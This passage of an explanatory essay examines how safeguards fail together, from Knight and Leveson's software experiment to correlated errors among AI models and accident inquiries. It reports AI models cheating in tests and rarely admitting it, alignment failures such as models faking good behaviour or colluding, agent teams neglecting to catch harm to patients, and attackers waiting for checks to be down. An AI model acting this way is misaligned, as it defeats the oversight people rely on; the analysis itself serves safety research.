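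The students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote software for a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the task with one another and answered their questions by email to avoid accidentally giving hints. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

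Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs and checked the outputs against those of a program they had good reason to trust. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, which is less than 1%.

If the programs had failed independently, their separate failure rates would have predicted how often two or more failed on the same input. With failure rates p₁ to p₂₇, the probability that none fails on a given input is

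P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, follows in the same way, and the probability that at least two fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If failures were independent, a million inputs would produce about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
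|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The total is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. In one pair of programs, the one written at Irvine failed on only 97 inputs, and the one written in Virginia failed on 94 of those. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

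The students made similar mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they had copied one another. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to pick a point and measure the angle between the lines from it to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but the first program failed every time the second did.

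Programs that shared a mistake didn't always fail together. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. An analyst who only counts shared mistakes can therefore overestimate how dependent the failures are.

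Having several programs still helped a great deal. On average, a group of three lost its correct majority on about 40 inputs in a million, while a single program failed on about 700. If failures had been independent, the group would have lost its majority on only about one. This evidence supports sceptics who argue that several safeguards make a disaster less likely, but the improvement was by a factor of about 17, rather than the several hundred expected under independence. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers shouldn't calculate the method's reliability by assuming independence, not that they should never use it.

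### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They said that it was a casual classroom exercise, that 200 tests were too few, that the task was too small to allow much variety, and that more disciplined teams at UCLA had got different results. Knight and Leveson answered these criticisms point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

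Knight and Leveson's best answer was that the UCLA researchers had never tested for independence. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults in the code and found few, but a vote compares the programs' outputs, not their code. Many of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults that seemed unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the program. Their reply was also convincing about the quality of their programs. Programs in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed on 27% of their test cases, compared with 0.07% in Knight and Leveson's, although the UCLA cases may have been harder.

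Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiment had allowed less variety than theirs. The UCLA team had given its programmers a 64-page specification that set out the algorithms to use, while Knight and Leveson's was short because it described only what the program had to do. Their students therefore had more freedom to solve the problem in different ways, but their programs still failed on the same inputs.

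A group led by Eckhardt at NASA then collected the same type of data on 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics favoured. The group, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, also found that the failures weren't independent. In a later analysis of the faults in the original programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to how people develop software would probably do little to prevent joint failures.

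The critics had a stronger argument about the programmers. Nearly all were students with little professional experience, and their programs were tiny by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs. On experience, they could cite only individual cases, such as a participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program tended to fail on the same inputs as that of a student with none.

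According to the critics' own figures, the team removed 82 faults from the UCLA programs before they passed their acceptance tests, and two of those faults were identical. Later testing found five more, of which two were again identical. These numbers are small, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that testing removes one person's slips more easily than misunderstandings that many people share. If so, ordinary testing of each safeguard could lower the probability of each failure but raise beta, because the failures that remain would be more dependent. An analyst who kept the old beta would then overestimate the benefit of testing.

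In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Agents from five vendors wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages, using Knight and Leveson's specification. Of the 69 programs, 21 failed the acceptance test. Shape of Code compared the number of joint failures with the number expected if failures were independent.

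| Programs | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Written by AI, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Written by AI, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| Written by AI, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI-written programs seem to have failed less often than the students', but in two of the three languages they failed together about 70 times as often as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students. Varying the vendor was evidently not enough to make the failures independent. It is unclear how much of the correlation came from the specification that all the programmers shared. Knight and Leveson thought their specification had no relevant flaws, but according to Shape of Code, no known published study has tested the effect of using one specification.

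A million inputs were enough to reject independence because the programs failed often enough to show a clear pattern. Safeguards against a catastrophe may fail together so rarely that nobody can check whether their failures are independent. US regulators interpret their rule for the most critical aircraft systems as allowing no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted. An analyst who calculates a one-in-a-billion risk by multiplying the failure rates of three safeguards relies on the same untested assumption.

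### Dependence at AND gates and OR gates

In the examples so far, dependence made the disaster more likely because every safeguard had to fail. If one failure is enough to cause the disaster, dependence makes it less likely. Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a disastrous model. The table compares a disaster that needs all three failures with one that needs only one.

| How the failures are related | All three fail (AND gate) | At least one fails (OR gate) |
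|---|---|---|
| No two ever occur together | 0% | 30% |
| Independent | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Careful or careless world | 0.34% | 24.9% |
| They always occur together | 10% | 10% |

The expected number of failures is 0.3 in every row. The kind of dependence in the last two rows makes failures cluster, so it is more likely both that everyone fails and that nobody does. With 20 developers, the chance of at least one failure is 88% if failures are independent, but 58% if the developers all operate in the same careful or careless world. The five laboratories that relied on the same flawed safety test were an extreme case, because they always reached the same conclusion.

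Finding that failures share causes therefore weakens both popular arguments. The argument that "too many things must go wrong" understates the risk if failures tend to happen together, and the argument that "too many things must go right" overstates it if successes do, as in the earlier example where humanity's general competence affected every requirement for survival.

The first row shows that dependence can also work in a sceptic's favour. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, in which case they never fail together and are safer than independent ones. Engineers can aim for this deliberately. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for ways their backup systems could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. An AI developer could similarly choose a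 second safety check because it can catch what the first one misses, even if it fails more often overall.

Assuming independence can cause a much larger error at an AND gate than at an OR gate. For three events with a probability of 10% each, the assumption can understate the risk by a factor of up to 100 at an AND gate, but can overstate it by a factor of at most 2.7 at an OR gate. The difference grows as the probabilities shrink. At 1% each, the factors are 10,000 and about 3.

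In the example of the rogue model and the thief, the two routes might share a cause, since a careless company could be bad at both testing its models and guarding them. If the estimates for the two routes already allow for that carelessness, the only further correction is for cases in which both disasters would occur, which the sum counts twice. That correction would lower the total from 0.0021 to no less than 0.0011. By contrast, the shared cause among the three checks multiplied the probability of the rogue-model route by 11, and a stronger one could have multiplied it by 100. An analyst with limited time should therefore look first for shared causes within each route, starting with the route that has the most safeguards.

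## Causes that AI failures share

AI companies increasingly rely on several imperfect safeguards at once, a strategy known as defence in depth. How well this works depends on whether the safeguards fail under the same conditions. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion if they were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai (2025) use this example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to introduce the question of how far the main techniques for aligning AI share weaknesses. To their knowledge, nobody had studied this question directly.

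### Conditions that could defeat several alignment techniques

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques, some in daily use and others only proposed:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, which may end up better than its supervisor.
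- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the result.
- Scientist AI: a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

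They then asked which of seven conditions would give each technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| The AI generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
| The AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| The AI learns early in training to fake good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes wider misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
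| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

Only Scientist AI avoids the first condition, because it doesn't depend on training a system to behave well. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap the most. Five of the seven conditions could cause all three to fail, largely because developers apply them to models that have already learned most of their abilities. Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from these cheap techniques, but they also cost the most. Debate and representation engineering cost less and share only the first condition, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Whether debate works in practice is still unclear.

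Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has a 10% chance of learning to fake good behaviour. If it does, each of the three techniques fails 80% of the time; otherwise, each fails 2% of the time. Each technique then fails about 10% of the time overall, but all three fail together 5.1% of the time, compared with 0.09% if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth technique with the same weakness would lower the chance that all fail only to 4.1%. Adding one that failed 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would lower it to 1.5%, even though that technique fails three times as often. This is why Dung and Mai want researchers to favour techniques that fail differently, even if they are somewhat less reliable.

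Their table can't supply such figures because it records only whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely the condition is or how often two techniques would fail together if it held. Some entries are also debatable. The table lists iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory, and they left out monitoring and safety testing, which may well fail for different reasons than training does. The table is more useful as a list of shared causes to investigate than as a basis for estimating a beta factor.

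### Questions that many models get wrong

Other researchers have measured shared failures directly, mostly with exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
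|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since many questions have one tempting wrong answer that would attract people too. But tempting answers can hardly explain how often some models agreed. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did accurate models from different companies.

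Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate job applicants. In their simulation, each employer interviewed its top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of this agreement is necessarily shared error. Still, treating the 20 employers as independent would have greatly underestimated how many applicants got no interview.

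For a safeguard, it often matters more whether two models fail on the same case than whether they give the same wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually do so on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version of this measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar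 mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Knowing how often each pair of models fails together isn't enough to determine how often a larger group does. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of them, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three might be wrong on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. Or all three might never be wrong together, with exactly two wrong on three-quarters of the questions and none wrong on the rest.

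*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that models failed together more often than the correlations between pairs of models predicted. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, compared with a predicted 2.3%. Seventeen cases aren't many, but the 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1% excludes the prediction. A few faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern.

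The correlation also depends heavily on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested forecasts of real events, found a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two excellent forecasters who both gave 90% to something that didn't happen would make the same error. But the usual correlation among human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3. If several AI models give similar estimates for the steps of a catastrophe scenario, their agreement may therefore not be independent confirmation.

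### When one model checks another

Developers often use one model to judge another's work, because people can't read everything that AI systems produce. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each wrong about 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong about 0.6% of the time. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often, or about 5% of the time. A second model would therefore catch only about 38% of the first model's errors, instead of the 92% it would catch if their errors were independent.

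A vote among all three models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer.

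Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from smaller, freely available models had a correlation of 0.206, which gives an effective number of 10/2.85, or about 3.5 independent judges. This figure describes how much evidence the judges give about an average error rate. It doesn't predict how accurate their vote will be, but it does help in choosing a panel. Adding five of the small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The effective number rose because the two groups made largely different mistakes.

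Votes can also help when models write software. When AI agents repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). This threefold improvement was far smaller than the one from votes among the students' programs in the original experiment.

Shared mistakes also bias the scores that judges give. A judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. This led the judges in Kim and colleagues' tests to overrate models less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues compared nine judges with 39 models and found an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after they allowed for the models' real accuracy, but it held for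 every judge.

Most of these experiments tested knowledge and judgement, and none tested a model that was trying to deceive its checker. A checker might recognise a dangerous plan more easily than a wrong exam answer, or it might have learned the same harmful aim as the model and let the plan through.

### How much behaviour differs between models

AI models differ widely in how often they cheat, which counts against treating all AI systems as one actor. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for the 25 scenarios of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how it behaves.

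Different rates don't show that failures are independent, though, because a rate measures how often one model cheats, not whether two models cheat in the same situations. If Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 cheated independently, both would cheat in about 4.1% of cases. The figure would be 8.0% if Grok cheated every time Gemini did, and zero if they never cheated in the same situation. All three possibilities fit the published rates. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a shared mistake made two programs fail at very different rates, but their failures were far from independent.

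The rates still mean that, in these tests, a disaster that needed all five models to cheat on the same task could happen at most 0.8% of the time, while one that needed only one of them to cheat would happen at least 62.8% of the time.

Models can also share a tendency but show it at different rates. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, took banned shortcuts. Asking the models afterwards whether they had cheated would have been a weak second safeguard, since they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI used another language model to look for cheating and warns that this method may have missed some, so its figures are lower bounds.

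### Software, competition and responsibility

Safeguards built around different AI models can depend on the same software. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but it knew of no mass attacks.

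An analyst who counted the break-in at each organisation as an independent step would have missed the flaw that the organisations shared. Similarly, if an AI company's monitoring, access controls and shutdown system all ran on software with the same flaw, one intruder might disable all three. A single repair for a shared flaw also protects everyone who installs it in time.

Competition can affect every developer's decisions at once. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, including any loss of performance. Developers that fear falling behind their rivals will all be reluctant to accept this tax. Competition also favours alignment techniques with a low safety tax, which have the most weaknesses in common.

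One company's choice can also affect the next company's. Suppose three developers decide in turn whether to drop an expensive safety test. The first has a 20% chance of dropping it. If it does, the second has a 50% chance of following, and if both do, the third has an 80% chance. All three drop the test 8% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each had an independent 20% chance. A law requiring the test would also affect all three, but in favour of safety. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less commercial pressure, could develop the more expensive techniques.

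Adding people or AI agents to a project can make each of them less likely to deal with a danger, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same programming task to one AI agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. The program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety.

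Programs written by teams of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

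Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the gap on the news task less well.

Counting nine agents as nine chances to notice a danger can overstate the protection they provide, because each agent may be less likely to check when it works in a team. Suppose a lone agent has an 80% chance of testing a finished program. If each of the nine had the same independent chance, somebody would almost certainly test it. But if working in a team lowered each agent's chance to 10%, the probability that anybody tested it would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, a larger group makes it more likely that somebody will act.

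Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and authorized to change any part of it. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

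### Opponents who choose their route

Unlike a pump, a human attacker or an AI with a harmful aim might look for a time when other safeguards are already broken. Terrorism analysts argued for years about whether the reactor engineers' methods could account for this. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviewed the US government's 2006 estimate of the risk from biological attacks. The reviewers found mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support, and they questioned how the government had represented terrorists' behaviour.

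The government's analysts often calculated risk by multiplying the threat (the probability of an attack), the vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and the consequences. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that this formula does not account for correlations between the three factors or for attackers adapting to what they learn. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the approach. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that those about terrorists are not fundamentally different from those about machines.

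Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with an example. An attacker can carry out one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded and nobody had prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The table shows the expected number of deaths.

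| Defence | The attacker simply picks B | The attacker first finds out whether B would work |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare heavily for B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Prepare lightly for both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's 30% and 60% are correct in both columns. In the second column, however, the attacker discovers in 40% of cases that B would fail and switches to A, so preparing heavily for B is no longer the best defence. The defender also needs to know what the attacker can find out, which the two success rates don't show.

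The same problem affects estimates of how much an AI safeguard helps. Suppose an analyst thinks that an attacker will take one route 90% of the time, with a 30% chance of success, and another 10% of the time, with a 20% chance. The total risk is 29%. If a new safeguard closes the first route and the analyst leaves the other numbers alone, the estimate falls to 2%. But an attacker who finds the first route closed can take the second every time, so the real risk is 20%.

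A patient attacker can also defeat safeguards that fail independently. If three checks are each down on a random 10% of days, an attack on a random day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting no working check. But an attacker who can see which checks are working, and waits until all three are down, has an 84% chance of getting such a day within five years.

These examples assume a well-informed opponent. Real attackers misjudge defences, and a failed attempt may expose them before they can try again. Unlike a pump, they may also be deterred by fear of being caught. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) still accepted threat, vulnerability and consequences as a suitable framework for breaking down risk, as long as analysts treat risk as some function of the three, not necessarily their product. Cox's alternative is to work out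 the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the least harm. For an AI scenario, this means re-estimating the later steps whenever a safeguard changes.

### How many dependencies a model can include

Jackson and colleagues' 2026 paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent. The paper questions this assumption because an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Most of the models also describe a single likely attack on fixed defences.

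Correcting the first assumption requires estimating how strongly each pair of parameters is related. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. The experts at the workshop doubted that this much detail is worthwhile when data are scarce. Each new estimate adds uncertainty, and an elaborate model can look more accurate than it is. The National Research Council had made much the same criticism of the bioterrorism models in 2008.

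Even all 45 pairs of steps might not be enough, since pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. A complete description of ten steps that each either happen or don't would need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 probabilities. An analyst who names one important shared cause, such as intense competition, needs only 21, one for the cause and two for each step (with and without the cause). This shortcut assumes that the steps are independent once the analyst knows whether the cause is present, so it works only if the analyst has picked the cause that matters most.

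## What accident inquiries show about the number of failures

After a real accident, investigators can establish which failures occurred and often what connected them. Official inquiries into two nuclear accidents, the loss of a space shuttle and the near-crash of an airliner each found many lapses. In all four cases, some failures that had seemed independent beforehand were connected.

### Four accidents

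On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started to replace the water, but the operators cut back the flow, and about half the core melted.

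At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve contributed to the operators' decision to turn down the pumps, so the mechanical failure and the human one were not independent. The valve was at the top of the tank that the operators used to judge how much water the reactor held. With the valve open, water rose in the tank, and the operators inferred from the gauge that the reactor was too full. An indicator light also misled them, because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was not damaged. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island in time.

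Investigators also found that somebody had left the valves on both emergency feedwater lines closed, a serious lapse that violated the plant's licence. Physics Today reports that an operator missed the two lights that showed this, one of them hidden by a maintenance tag, and that the operators took eight minutes to open the valves. The delay added to the confusion but had little effect on the damage.

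On May 5, 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 left Miami for the Bahamas with 172 people on board. One of its three engines ran low on oil, so the crew shut it down and turned back. Then the oil gauges for the other two engines fell to zero. The captain put the chance that all three had really run out of oil at "one in millions", and the crew looked for an electrical fault that could affect every gauge. Both remaining engines then stopped. The aircraft glided down to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the first engine and landed safely.

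The crew were right to suspect a shared cause, but it was in the engines, not the gauges. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* traces it to the night before. Each engine had a magnetic detector in its oil line to catch metal particles, an early sign of damage, and two mechanics replaced all three detectors. They usually took detectors from the foreman's office with the rubber seals already fitted. That night the office had none, so one mechanic fetched three from the stockroom and gave one to his colleague. None had seals, and neither man checked. They then turned each engine with its starter for about ten seconds to look for leaks, but Eastern's later tests showed that a leak took about 20 seconds to appear.

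Eastern's records allow a calculation that is rarely possible for accidents. The airline had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981 and had had 12 earlier incidents with them, or about 1.2 for every 10,000 changes. If each incident involved one engine and mistakes on different engines were independent, the probability of a mistake on all three in one night would be

0.00012³ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹²

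or about one in 580 billion. It actually happened once in roughly 33,000 checks. Including the accident, 15 detectors had gone wrong, three of them from a cause that affected the whole set, so the beta factor was about 20%. An estimate based on a single joint failure is very uncertain, but independence is out of the question.

The checks were a safety measure. After several engine failures, the manufacturer had recommended inspecting the detectors about every 25 flight-hours. Eastern had been inspecting them about every 90 hours and changed to about every 22. This gave earlier warning of damaged engines, but it also meant the same mechanics opened the oil systems of all three engines about four times as often.

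Each joint between the segments of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had two rubber seals, the second meant to hold if the first failed. On January 28, 1986, both seals in one joint failed, and the seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew the seals weren't independent. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned the night before that if hot gas ate through the first seal, the second was less likely to work. The cold that morning affected both. Since December 1982, NASA had officially classed the seals as having no backup.

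The launch also had to pass four levels of review, which were less independent than they looked. In 1985, after damage to a second seal on an earlier flight, NASA restricted further launches, but the booster project's manager waived the restriction six times in a row. Officials at the two highest levels knew of neither the restriction nor the waivers. The night before the launch, Thiokol advised against flying below 53°F, then its managers reversed the advice over their engineers' objections. A manager at NASA's Marshall centre chose not to tell the top two levels about the dispute, so their reviews could offer little protection against a danger the lower levels had already dismissed. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

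At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the earthquake of March 11, 2011 cut off the plant's outside electricity, and the tsunami that followed knocked out its backup supplies. This loss of power led to partial meltdowns in three reactors, according to the World Socialist Web Site's (2012) account of the parliamentary inquiry. Much of the backup equipment stood low and close to the sea, where a single wave could flood it. The emergency generators were therefore less independent of the outside supply, and of the generators at neighbouring reactors, than they looked. An air-cooled generator on higher ground survived and supplied the plant's fifth and sixth reactors, which did not melt down.

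The parliamentary inquiry thought the company's precautions and the regulator's supervision had also failed together. beSpacific's *Report* reproduces its conclusion that the accident was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident* adds that the inquiry called the regulator's relationship with TEPCO "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to police. A regulator adds little protection as a second check if it defers to the company.

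None of these inquiries gave a total number of failures, so the counts below depend on judgments about what to count. They include only failures that contributed to the outcome, and they treat repeated choices of the same kind as one decision.

| Accident | Actors | Decisions | Technical failures | Shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 4: operators, owner, manufacturer, regulator | 2: failing to pass on the 1977 lesson, cutting back the emergency water | 3: feedwater pumps, relief valve, misleading light | 1: the open valve made the water gauge read high |
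| Eastern 855 | 4: two mechanics, the airline's managers, the regulator | 3: fitting unchecked parts, a ten-second test, blaming individuals for earlier leaks | 3: an oil leak in each engine | 2: one set of parts, one habit of assuming the seals were there |
| Challenger | 3: managers at Thiokol, managers at Marshall, senior NASA officials | 4: waiving the restriction, reversing the advice, not passing on the dispute, launching | 2: both seals in one joint | 2: cold, and reviews that relied on the same people for information |
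| Fukushima | 3: TEPCO, regulators, government | 2: leaving the plant unprotected, allowing it to run that way | 5: outside power, backup power, cooling in three reactors | 2: an earthquake with its tsunami, and regulatory capture |

Each accident involved five to seven decisions and technical failures in total. Counting the six Challenger waivers separately would raise the number of decisions in that accident from four to nine without making it any less likely. Shared causes are more informative than these totals. Three engines leaked because of one set of parts, and most of Fukushima's technical failures followed from one earthquake and its tsunami.

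### Normal accidents and Swiss cheese

The sociologist Charles Perrow and the psychologist James Reason offered rival explanations of why so many failures coincide. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which draws heavily on Three Mile Island, Perrow blamed the structure of certain technologies. Their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are "tightly coupled", so one failure leads to the next before anybody can understand what is happening. Small failures happen all the time, and in such a system some combination of them will eventually cause a disaster. Adding safeguards may make things worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

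Three Mile Island fits this account well, since the operators misjudged how much water the reactor held because of a stuck valve. Critics usually object that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so it is hard to say in advance which systems the theory covers. Andrew Hopkins questioned even Perrow's main example in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). He argued that bad management explains the accident better, partly because the warning from Davis-Besse had shown what could happen.

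James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people on the spot, such as fitting a part without its seals. Others are "latent conditions", which designers and managers may have created years earlier and can weaken several defences at once. Cappelen and colleagues use the same model for their four survival stories.

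Reason's account fits the Eastern accident better than Perrow's does. It is easy to understand why an engine with a missing seal loses oil, and both the airline and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew of all 12 earlier incidents. They blamed each one on a careless mechanic, whom the airline disciplined or retrained. The NTSB thought they should have concluded from the number of incidents that the system was at fault. But Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who turned Reason's ideas into a method for investigating air accidents, complained in 2000 that his model never defines the holes. The model also doesn't explain why the holes line up. Someone who imagines them moving at random will multiply the chances of a hole in each slice, a mistake that the idea of latent conditions should help people avoid.

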